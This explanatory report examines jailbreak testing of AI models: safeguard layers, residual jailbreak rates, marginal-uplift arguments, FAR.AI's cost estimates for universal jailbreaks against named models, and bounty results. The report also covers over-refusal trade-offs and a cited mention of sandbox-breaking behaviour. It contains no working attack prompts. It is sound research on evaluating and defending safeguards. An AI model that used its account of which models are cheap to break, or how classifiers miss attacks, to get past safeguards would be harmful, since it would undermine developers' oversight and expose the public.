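# Acceptable residual jailbreak rates and the marginal-uplift case for deploying AI models

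## The argument for deploying a model whose safeguards can be bypassed

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn specialist knowledge in training, some of which could help a person break into a computer network or make a weapon. Developers therefore release them to the public with safeguards. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for abuse, and control who can use each version. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past these safeguards and produces output the developer meant to block. Developers know that some jailbreaks will work, but they justify release with the marginal-uplift case, which holds that few attacks succeed and that a successful one gives the attacker little beyond what public information, ordinary software or other models already offer.

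Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the model the company had released to the public that June, calls it "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks and predicts many minor ones and some harmful ones. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, traces the weakness to machine learning itself. A model learns which requests to refuse from a limited set of examples, so the line it draws is approximate, and attackers can search for the places where it is wrong. Good defences make those places harder to find, but a standard of zero jailbreaks would still rule out every release. The dispute is therefore over how much harm each successful jailbreak could do and how large a residual jailbreak rate to accept, meaning the share of a stated set of attacks that still succeed with the safeguards in place.

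### What each safeguard does

Developers could in principle remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of guarding it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, gives a discouraging review of such attempts in a report on its members' practices. The biology that helps a model with vaccine research could also help someone modify a pathogen, so thorough filtering of the training data would remove much of what legitimate scientists want. Developers can also try to make a finished model unlearn a subject, but fairly modest further training may restore the knowledge. For now, they mostly leave the capability in and rely on layers of safeguards around it.

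Refusal training is the innermost layer of safeguards. After the main training run, developers show the model examples of declining dangerous requests, or reward it for declining, until refusal becomes its usual response. This changes the model's behaviour but does not remove the underlying ability, so an adversarial prompt can still draw it out. If developers push the training too far, the model starts to refuse ordinary medical questions.

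Classifiers are smaller models, separate from the main model, that read requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic passes the request to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead. The developer chooses how strict to make a classifier. A stricter one misses less harmful content but also blocks more harmless requests, which are called false refusals. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that it believes are probably harmless. It calls this band the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

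Account monitoring mostly works after the fact. Developers search their logs for patterns that no single conversation would show, and can then cut off the user or, in severe cases, go to the police. Privacy limits how much data they can keep. Access controls work before the conversation starts. For example, Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations.

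Testers usually count a jailbreak as successful once it gets past refusal training and the classifiers. The developer may still review the attacker's account days later. Tests that end when the model answers don't cover this monitoring, so a published success rate can overstate what a real attacker would get away with. It is hard to say how much monitoring helps, since a person who needs only one good answer may not care about losing the account afterwards.

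### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unblocks little beyond one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works on most or all harmful requests in a domain. Breadth matters because serious attacks usually have several steps, and someone with a narrow jailbreak for one step is stuck at the others unless they find a new jailbreak for each.

Definitions of a "universal" jailbreak differ between documents. CNAS uses the term when the same added text elicits prohibited answers to many different requests, possibly in unrelated domains. Anthropic uses it for a prompt that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours. The Frontier Model Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework of November 2026 avoids the word and scores scope from zero to three. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the top score goes to a technique that works,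 without redesign, across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack work. "No known universal jailbreak" is therefore a weak assurance unless the reader knows which definition is being used.

Anthropic adds a milder grade, the minor jailbreak. It applies when a request gets past the classifier that should have been blocked, but the request falls only within the safety margin, where requests are probably harmless. In June 2026 the company graded every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then as minor. That may well have been right, but Anthropic both grades the jailbreaks and decides where the margin lies.

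### The case in steps

Two more terms are necessary before the argument can run. The baseline is what an attacker could do without this model, using public information, tools and other models. Uplift is the increase in the attacker's chance of success, or the saving in time or skill, that comes from using it. The case then goes:

1. The model has a capability that could do serious harm in the wrong hands.
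2. The safeguards stop most attempts to reach that capability.
3. What still gets through adds little to the baseline.
4. Stricter safeguards, or no release at all, would cost legitimate users a good deal.
5. Therefore the developer may deploy the model.

Anthropic makes every step of this argument in its statements about its Fable models, though they are scattered over several documents. The company has a product to sell, but the danger is the step it has the least motive to exaggerate. In its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that without safeguards people could misuse the model's abilities, in cybersecurity among other areas, to cause serious damage. In its *System Card* (2026) for the successor, Fable 5.1, it similarly judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological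 weapon, though it could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

The danger premise is in tension with the uplift premise. A model needs special safeguards only if it can do things that existing tools cannot, and in that case a jailbreak that exposes those abilities adds a lot. Anthropic responds that the leaks come from the safety margin or from one narrow behaviour, while the classifiers still protect the expert-level abilities. The company argued this about the jailbreak that led to the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, reporting that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. The uplift premise is therefore a claim about which of the model's abilities leak, and a universal jailbreak would make it false.

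The figures supporting the cost premise all come from Anthropic. At launch, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August the company cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work such as virology. By November, Anthropic was recording about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and called the new safeguards equally robust, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). If they are equally robust, much of the blocking users faced in September was due to immature classifiers, and safety and usefulness conflict less than figures from a single point in time suggest.

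Comparing a new model with weaker ones also weakens the premise that strict safeguards deprive legitimate users of much help. When Fable 5 blocks a legitimate request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, so the user loses only the difference between the two models' answers. If a leak is harmless because weaker models offer the same help, a security professional who is blocked can use those models too. Legitimate users lose the most from strict safeguards where the new model is far better than the alternatives, which is also where a leak would do the most damage. The Frontier Model Forum rightly says that firms must weigh the benefits to defenders, since so many cyber capabilities help both attackers and defenders. But those benefits, like the harms, need to be measured against what weaker models already offer.

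Deciding to deploy on the basis of these premises is a judgement. According to the Frontier Model Forum, when a model crosses a capability threshold, its members add extra safeguards and then assess whether the residual risk is acceptable. Some developers have begun to write this up in the manner of a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system's risk stays below a stated threshold. Anthropic published a report of roughly this kind for a Claude 4 model.

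### Few successes and weak successes

The claim that few attacks succeed (the rate claim) is about the safeguards, while the claim that successful attacks do not help much (the uplift claim) is about the model, the attacker and whatever else the attacker could use. The two need different evidence, but people easily confuse them because either one sounds reassuring alone.

To support a claim about the jailbreak rate, a developer needs to have people attack the system and count how often they succeed. The attackers should have about the same skill, time and money as the people the developer worries about, and they should face the whole system as users meet it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that findings depend on how closely the test resembles real use, and says many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect real adversaries to have, so that the estimate errs on the side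 of caution. Results differ widely between models. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that two of four leading models withstood attacks under identical conditions, while the other two were each broken for under $300. Results also depend on the attacker's persistence. The testing company Gray Swan publishes the chance of a break within one attempt and, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, also found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

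The uplift claim needs separate evidence, which comes from comparing how the same sort of person does on the same task with and without the model. The result depends heavily on the sort of person. In the draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that Anthropic published in July 2026, "capability gain", which the company equates with uplift, depends on whether the output is useful to experts as well as novices. If a technique yields many answers but only a few work, the score falls because the attacker needs expertise to sort them. The company's weapons threshold, by contrast, concerns help to people with only basic training. A model could give substantial uplift by one of these measures and almost none by the other.

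A jailbreak's severity also depends on when it occurs. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability from December 2021. A hypothetical jailbreak that led a model to discover it that month would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, even with identical model behaviour, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

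A model can have a low jailbreak rate without having a small marginal uplift, and the reverse is also possible. For example, safeguards might stop nearly every attempt, but one unreliable technique could succeed once and reveal a previously unknown flaw in very widely used software. The jailbreak rate would be very low, but the uplift would be enormous. Anthropic's scale lets assessors raise the final rating when a single output is harmful enough, even if the technique behind it is narrow or unreliable. If the jailbreak rate stays constant, a more capable model makes the problem worse because each successful jailbreak provides more uplift.

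By contrast, the rate claim failed for determined testers in a covert test by the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* reports that four popular chatbots all refused at first to help plan an attack, but in under 12 hours each had produced a plan that the investigators judged viable. The article treats the importance of this result as a separate question, which depends on the other defences behind the chatbot. Testing the uplift claim would also require knowing what the same investigators could have managed in 12 hours with a search engine.

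The industry has recently given uplift priority over other measures of a jailbreak's severity. In the Frontier Model Forum's November framework, as Tom's Hardware describes it, the capability gain score sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, so a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools gets the lowest rating however easy it is to use. The forum adds that a score of zero does not mean a jailbreak is harmless, and it advises against relying on this first version while comments are open until 21 December. CNAS separately scores how many requests a jailbreak works on and how dangerous the unlocked content is, and neither score caps the other. That seems the safer design for anyone worried that the baseline for measuring uplift is set too high.

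### Origin in the open-weight debate

The uplift claim is older than these frameworks. It came out of a debate among policymakers in 2023 and 2024 about open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical parameters for anyone to download. Critics feared that such models would help people make bioweapons or run scams. A policy brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, argued that the right measure was marginal risk "relative to (a) closed models or (b) pre-existing technologies", as *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises it.

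Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea of marginal risk into a procedure. An analyst names the threat and the attackers, establishes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how hard the added risk is to defend against, and states the assumptions. The researchers applied the procedure to seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six incomplete. In their own trial analyses, they found the marginal risk low at the time for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, since attackers had long used automated tools and defenders could use the models too. They found it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open models let non-experts easily do what once took skill. The cybersecurity finding is now out of date, since it described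 the models of early 2024, and the researchers expected the risk to change as capabilities grew.

An open-weight developer cannot see how people use the model, recall it, or stop users from training the refusals away. In the debate over open weights, developers could therefore hardly argue that jailbreaks were rare enough, and had to rely entirely on the claim that the model added little marginal uplift. Developers of closed models can make both arguments, and they can patch a classifier overnight. Each argument can make up for weaknesses in the other, which makes the combined case stronger when both are sound and harder to check when one is not.

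Kapoor and colleagues wrote that their method is not a complete basis for release decisions, because it has no way to weigh the benefits of release against the marginal risk, ignores what society loses when a developer withholds a model, and cannot account for risks nobody has thought of. They also said that a study's being incomplete does not mean that its authors were wrong or that risk has increased. They did not claim that a lack of good evidence of marginal risk means the marginal risk is low.

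The choice of baseline remains an open question, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still finds that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models, and it warns that a comparison made on release day does not establish how much harm may follow. The baselines are also somewhat circular, because Kapoor and colleagues judged open models against a background that included the fallible safeguards of closed models, while closed developers now judge their own safeguard failures against a background that includes other available models, including those with weaker safeguards.

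## How residual jailbreak rates are measured

Testers use three kinds of measurement to test the claim that few attacks succeed. They count successes on a fixed set of attack prompts, estimate the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, or time how long experts take to find one. These measurements can't be converted into one another, and a developer could do well on all three without knowing how likely a determined person is to jailbreak the model.

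### Success on a fixed set of attacks

The simplest test is to send the model a large number of attack prompts and report the share that draws a harmful answer. The best-known result comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the company's first generation of classifiers for blocking jailbreaks. Anthropic wrote rules about which content to allow (mustard recipes, but not recipes for mustard gas), had Claude generate example prompts and answers from those rules, and trained the classifiers on the examples. Its researchers then generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

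With that many prompts, chance could shift the measured rate by only about 0.4 percentage points either way, and the choice of prompts matters far more. Anthropic made the test hard by including many of the strongest attacks of the time and some aimed at classifiers. But it had also rewritten its training examples in the style of known jailbreaks, so the test prompts may have resembled the training data more than an outsider's prompts would. Anthropic warned that new techniques might get past the system.

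*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests. MLCommons is an industry consortium that publishes standard tests for AI systems. The models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the same requests rewritten with known jailbreak methods. On that evidence jailbreaks look like a modest problem, whereas Anthropic's unguarded model failed 86% of the time.

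Much of the difference probably comes from the tests. Anthropic picked strong attacks, while Maple and colleagues averaged over eleven attack methods of varying strength and eleven kinds of harm, from defamation to violent crime. A real attacker who finds a method that works can drop the others, so the average understates what that attacker can do. All eight models were also open-weight, so the results are a poor guide to a hosted service with classifiers and monitoring.

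Unlike a bare success rate, the benchmark includes a plain-request baseline. The researchers subtract the rate of unsafe answers to plain requests from the rate under attack and call the 7.57-point difference the Resilience Gap. The gap was about 21 points for the three smallest models. For three of the five larger models it was negative, meaning that they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when asked plainly. Perhaps those models are robust, but Maple and colleagues also suggest that a model may fail to understand the rewritten prompt, that the automated graders may have erred, or that the model refuses anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. A model that refuses prompts because of how they look will also turn away some harmless users, which an attack success rate does not measure.

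In 2026 Anthropic described a successor to its 2025 classifiers. A probe that takes little compute reads the model's internal activity to screen every exchange, and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier that sees the question and the answer together. Red-teamers, who attack a system to test it, made 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability, which Anthropic expresses as 0.005 per thousand queries. The 2025 figure of 4.4% is 44 per thousand, but the difference between the two figures doesn't establish that the system improved almost nine-thousandfold.

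The two figures can't be compared. The 4.4% is the share of finished jailbreak prompts that succeeded. The newer figure is the number of distinct serious weaknesses relative to all the messages testers sent, including attempts that failed, and one weakness could let through any number of harmful requests. Anthropic says the new system has the lowest successful attack rate of anything it has tested, which may well be true, but its announcement doesn't give the new system's success rate on the 2025 prompts, which readers would need to compare the two systems.

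The definition of a successful jailbreak can also change. For Anthropic's system card on Fable 5.1, Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against the model with 200 cybersecurity questions, half of them harmful and half dual-use (useful to attackers and defenders alike). The attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. In a separate test on 24 pieces of flawed code, it got the model to point out the flaws. Anthropic did not treat this as a failure, because it allows anyone to use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Its stricter safeguards for Fable 5 had blocked much of that work, so the same answer could have counted as a jailbreak in July and been allowed in September.

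### From one prompt to one attacker

An attacker facing a 4.4% success rate per prompt has a higher overall chance of success, because they can try again. If each try independently has a 4.4% chance of working, the probability that at least one of 20 tries works is 1 − 0.956^20, or about 59%. It passes 50% at 16 tries and reaches 95% at 67. Without the classifiers, it would have reached 98% in two tries. The classifiers therefore help a great deal, but on this arithmetic they would delay a patient attacker by only an afternoon.

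The arithmetic is too simple, because tries aren't independent. Ten rewordings of one jailbreak mostly all work or all fail. Repeating a plain request seems to achieve very little. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the paper behind FAR.AI's ranking of model safeguards, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) sent each harmful request to each model ten times without a jailbreak and counted a success if at least one answer helped. In chemistry and explosives, almost every request still failed on every model.

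Attackers differ in the techniques they know. Suppose that one attacker in ten knows a technique that works 44% of the time and the other nine know nothing that works. The average success rate per prompt is 4.4%, but after 20 tries only about 10% of attackers have succeeded, compared with 59% if every attempt by every attacker had an independent 4.4% chance of working.

However, an attacker who learns from each refusal will do better on the twentieth try than on the first. If the chance of success starts at 4.4% and rises by one percentage point with every try, the attacker has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. But a developer that monitors accounts may block the attacker before then. The same published figure is therefore compatible with an overall chance of 10% or 95%, depending on assumptions that a fixed set of prompts cannot test.

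The number of answers an attacker needs also matters. Suppose a multi-step attack requires ten separate answers, with one try at each. If each try has an independent 4.4% chance of success, the odds of getting all ten are well under one in a trillion. A technique that works on nearly every request in the domain would make the odds good. Testers who worry about weapons therefore spend most of their effort looking for universal jailbreaks, and a low average rate offers little reassurance if one exists.

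### The cost of finding a universal jailbreak

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI tried to estimate the cost of a universal jailbreak. They collected 67 jailbreak building blocks, mostly from public papers, code and forums, and adapted most of them because developers tend to patch the exact prompts that circulate. The blocks combine in more than 100 million valid ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand.

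The team tested the combinations on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests ask for specific technical information with little legitimate use, and the other half are openly malicious. Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team screened in stages. To advance, a combination had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain and then on at least half of 24 new ones. A combination that passed both screens counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one domain.

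| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-built combinations | Spending per jailbreak found at random | Estimated cost of finding one, by domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206; over $14,200 in biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581; over $14,200 in biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 in every domain |
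| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 in every domain |

The gap between the two pairs of models is too wide for any plausible change in method to close. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain. FAR.AI had also tested the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found nothing in them either. Developers can fix one domain and leave the others exposed. The expert's set contained ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains the newer model was about as exposed as the old one or more so.

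The two dollar columns measure different things. Spending per jailbreak is the total bill divided by the number found, and it makes a model look very cheap to break if the finds are all variations on one trick. The launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, gives $24 as the price of breaking Grok 4.5 in cyber on this measure. The estimated cost in the same domain is $206. FAR.AI gets that figure by modelling an attacker who needs only one jailbreak and stops there:

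estimated cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before one works × duplication factor

The modelled attacker tries each combination on 8 requests and drops it unless at least half succeed. The attacker tests each surviving combination on another 95 requests, for a total of 103, which is enough to be fairly sure that it meets the 75% threshold. If one combination in ten survives, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination, compared with 103 if the attacker always runs the long test. Without the short screen, the estimated cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro rises to between $1,900 and $6,200, again excluding biology.

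The duplication factor adjusts the cost for tricks that resemble each other. FAR.AI bases it on how many building blocks each pair of working combinations shares. Ten working combinations that share none leave the cost unchanged, while ten versions of a single idea multiply it by ten, because the attacker has only one idea to find instead of ten. The same dependence between attempts undermines the 59% figure, but FAR.AI at least tries to measure it.

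FAR.AI calculated the $14,200 differently because it found no working combination to price. It used a standard statistical rule that when n random trials all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in n, with 95% confidence. For 1,000 random combinations that is 0.3%, which in a pool of more than 100 million would be about 300,000 working combinations. The result therefore shows that working combinations are rare and expensive to find by chance, but it doesn't rule them out. The figure for Grok 4.5 in biology is identical, so it reflects how much FAR.AI searched and can't be used to rank Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol.

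A serious attacker wouldn't rely on luck. The hand-built set did far better than the random one against the weak models, even though its author had not tailored it to any of them. Timm and colleagues also left out adaptive attacks, which use the target's responses to refine the next attempt, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. They say such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The clean results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore good evidence that these models resist someone who borrows known tricks, but weak evidence that they would resist a skilled team that picks one of them and keeps attacking it.

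The automated graders are another weak point. FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 responses by hand and found that the graders wrongly flagged only 2.3% of harmless or failed responses but missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks, including a third of those in biology. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that always worked would score about 76% overall, just above the 75% bar, and about 67% in biology, below it. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because the expert's set would then have been very unlikely to produce ten universal biology jailbreaks against Grok 4.3. Still, the published counts are probably too low, and the good biology results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are somewhat suspect.

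Timm and colleagues argue that these errors don't change the ranking, because the graders missed about as many jailbreaks on one weak model as on the other. For the strong models nobody can check. The staff labelled 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and in the end judged none of them a real jailbreak, so there was nothing for the graders to miss. (The MLCommons graders erred in the opposite direction, marking safe answers as unsafe, and Maple and colleagues withheld each model's results by type of harm partly for this reason.)

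FAR.AI turned the exercise into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards that prevent any known or easily found version of these attacks from reliably getting working help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model that fails lacks defences that other developers have publicly described and already use, but a model that passes may still be insecure. This is a sensible way to interpret the results, because the test catches known weaknesses much better than unknown ones.

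### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models and works with their developers, measures how long its own specialists take to jailbreak a model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies of the institute reported that his team had broken every system it tested, but that the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The improvement was uneven, with jailbreaks for biological misuse taking about 5 hours and those for other harmful content about 10 minutes, presumably because developers had focused on biology.

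Davies defines a universal jailbreak as a reusable method that yields accurate harmful information throughout a process that takes many exchanges with the model. Testing for one comes closer to measuring what a weapon-maker would need than scoring answers to a list of separate questions. He also found that a model's general capability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks, so developers can't expect the problem to shrink as models become more capable.

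The number of hours testers need to find a jailbreak is easy to understand but hard to apply to other people. Davies' team had been looking for jailbreaks for two years when he gave the talk. A beginner might need weeks, or no time at all if somebody posts the technique online, because the measure covers only the first discovery. Changes in the hours also reflect improvements in both the safeguards and the testers' skill.

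Seven hours of a specialist's time at a generous $300 an hour costs $2,100, far below the $14,200 that FAR.AI gives as a minimum for the best-defended models in 2026. The figures don't contradict each other, since the models and dates differ, but the gap suggests that a person who adapts can be much cheaper than a search that doesn't.

The institute's figures date from December 2025, before the release of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and newer tests suggest longer times. Anthropic's red-teamers spent over 1,700 hours on its next-generation classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. Before Fable 5.1 was released in September 2026, the contractor Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get the model to reproduce known software exploits, and it didn't find a universal jailbreak either. Because neither effort succeeded, these hours are only lower limits, and Anthropic organised both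 tests and published the results. The tests also don't show how long an attacker would need to find a narrower jailbreak.

Trajectory Labs reported eleven candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that its policy allows the individual answers, although four of the sessions ended with a working exploit that a weaker model had helped to complete. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results alone. This may be correct, but it is a claim about uplift, and Anthropic is using it to decide whether a jailbreak took place. The jailbreak rate and the uplift are therefore no longer separate evidence, and the same 74 hours support a count of eleven breaks or a count close to zero.

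### False refusals and the safety margin

Any developer could get its jailbreak rate to zero by blocking everything, so a rate means little without the number of harmless requests that the safeguards also block. A classifier typically scores each exchange for how harmful it looks, and the developer makes the classifier stricter by lowering the score at which blocking starts. Because harmful requests are rare, most of what a strict classifier blocks can easily be harmless. If 100 conversations in a million are dangerous, a classifier that blocks all of them and 0.38% of the rest blocks about 38 harmless conversations for each dangerous one.

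Anthropic compared refusals on 5,000 real conversations with and without its 2025 classifiers and found 0.38 percentage points more refusals with them on, or about 19 conversations. The increase was not statistically significant, but a sample of 5,000 is too small to measure a difference of this size precisely. The classifiers also needed 23.7% more computing power. An earlier prototype had withstood a long period of human testing, but it refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The low refusal figures belong to its successor, which Anthropic had at that point judged about as robust based only on synthetic prompts.

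Better design can reduce the trade-off. In the next-generation system, when the first-stage probe flags an exchange, the exchange goes to a stronger classifier instead of being refused outright, so the probe can flag more readily. Anthropic measured a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries over a month of real traffic, with roughly 1% more computing power.

The trade-off between harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests is easiest to see when one intervention changes both rates. For its Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic tested the model on plainly harmful requests in seven languages, without classifiers or jailbreaks. Through the API, with no extra instructions, 5.33% of the answers were harmful by Anthropic's strict grading, and the model refused none of the harmless requests in a companion test. On claude.ai, where Anthropic adds standing instructions, harmful answers fell to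 0.47% and refusals of harmless requests rose to 0.34%. Reporting both rates lets readers judge this trade-off, which most people would accept.

The safety margin is a deliberate choice to accept more false refusals. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) sorts requests into four groups by danger: clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely harmless, and clearly harmless. A perfect classifier would block only the first two. Because no classifier is perfect, the safety margin extends blocking to very likely harmless requests. If an attacker makes a dangerous request look somewhat more innocent, the classifier may still block it.

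When Fable 5 launched in June, this buffer covered almost all of biology, so a weaker model might answer a question about a lab result. Anthropic said it accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. For the August update, which cut biology blocks by about 85%, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained it.

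Anthropic kept the biology safeguards in Fable 5.1 but changed the cybersecurity ones. Because the new model was better at offensive cybersecurity work, the company chose a wider safety margin, but it also reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 produced at launch. Some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

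A developer can widen the margin and still block fewer requests, because it can reduce blocks in several ways. It can train a classifier that separates harmful from harmless requests more accurately, which need not let more attacks through. It can narrow the margin, which probably would let more through. Or it can permit a whole type of request, as Anthropic did when it allowed requests to find vulnerabilities in source code. This last change reduces both blocks and recorded jailbreaks, because an answer the policy permits doesn't count as a jailbreak. The change may well be justified, since defenders need to find flaws in their own code, but comparing jailbreak rates before and after it would be misleading.

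A request from the margin that gets through counts as a minor jailbreak. A wider margin contains more requests that should be blocked, so testers can find more minor jailbreaks, and a cautious developer may end up with a longer list than a careless one.

### How developers report missed attacks

Anthropic's 2025 post reported that 4.4% of attacks got through one system and that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, so readers could judge the trade-off for themselves. Its August 2026 post on biology reports an 85% reduction in blocks but doesn't give a rate for missed attacks. Anthropic says only that it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the reduction came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a smaller safety margin. The missing rate matters especially in biology,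 where Anthropic itself says Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift.

Anthropic's reporting on cybersecurity was better in September. The Fable 5.1 system card reports the share of harmful examples that the classifiers flag and how often they block defensive work. But the classifiers got the maximum score on that test, so it can't reveal a small loss of protection.

The more informative check in the card uses an adaptive attacker. Anthropic tells a model without safeguards to act as a malicious user and gives it 400 calls to the protected model. The attacker sees when it is blocked and can try another approach. An automated check then determines whether it achieved a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files in a sandbox. Over eight runs per model, Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5. This design is close to right because it measures whether an attacker with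 a limited budget succeeds, rather than whether individual prompts do, and it accounts for the learning between attempts that makes the 59% calculation unreliable. The result also suggests that Anthropic's cyber changes did not weaken protection much, at least against an attacker of that skill. However, Anthropic designed and ran the test itself, and the test covers only cybersecurity.

Commercial pressure helps to explain why developers publish more about false refusals than about missed attacks. Customers notice false refusals and complain. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly for this reason. Only the victim is likely to complain about a missed attack, and the developer may never hear of it.

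Outsiders who find missed jailbreaks have trouble publishing them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that confidentiality agreements suppress disclosure and that developers have an incentive to play down the severity of what researchers report. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which has a stake in more open reporting, but it also tests models before release, so he has seen the process from the inside.

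Developers do have a good reason for some secrecy, since a detailed table of misses would show attackers which weaknesses to target. Maple and colleagues faced the same problem and compromised by publishing overall rates and their graders' error rates, while keeping the prompts and finer breakdowns for authorised reviewers. A miss rate for biology as a whole, measured with the same prompts before and after the August update, would have revealed little that attackers could use.

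## What jailbreak bounty programs found

A bounty program pays outsiders who find and report a jailbreak. Unlike a fixed set of prompts, it attracts people who adapt their attacks and have a financial reason to keep trying. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic and OpenAI were the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks in August 2026. Anthropic has published results from several programs, which found between zero and four universal jailbreaks each. OpenAI has announced four programs on biological misuse but doesn't appear to have published any of their results.

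### Anthropic's prototype test

In 2024 Anthropic had people try to jailbreak Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by a prototype of its classifiers. It ran the program through HackerOne, a platform that manages bounties for software flaws. Anthropic received 800 applications, had another Claude model score applicants for effort, skill and ethics, and invited 405 people, most of whom had some jailbreaking experience. It counted 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

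Participants had to find one technique that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also collected answers from a version of Claude without safeguards. An automated grader counted a question as answered if the participant's answer contained at least half as much of the key information as that version's answer. Payment rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000. For most of the program, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit once.

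None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When Anthropic required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports. Anthropic paid $95,000, nearly all of it for partial successes.

Anthropic usually says participants spent over 3,000 hours on the program, which is the low end of its estimate. Its central estimate from usage logs was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. It calibrated that estimate on participants' self-reported hours, so the true figure may be lower.

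One report at first appeared to show a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic attributed its success to a bug that let a short stretch of text through after the classifier had flagged it. Discounting the result is fair when judging the classifier, but an attacker would still have had the answers. In its 2026 paper on later versions, Anthropic lists reliable infrastructure as a security requirement because such bugs can work as jailbreaks.

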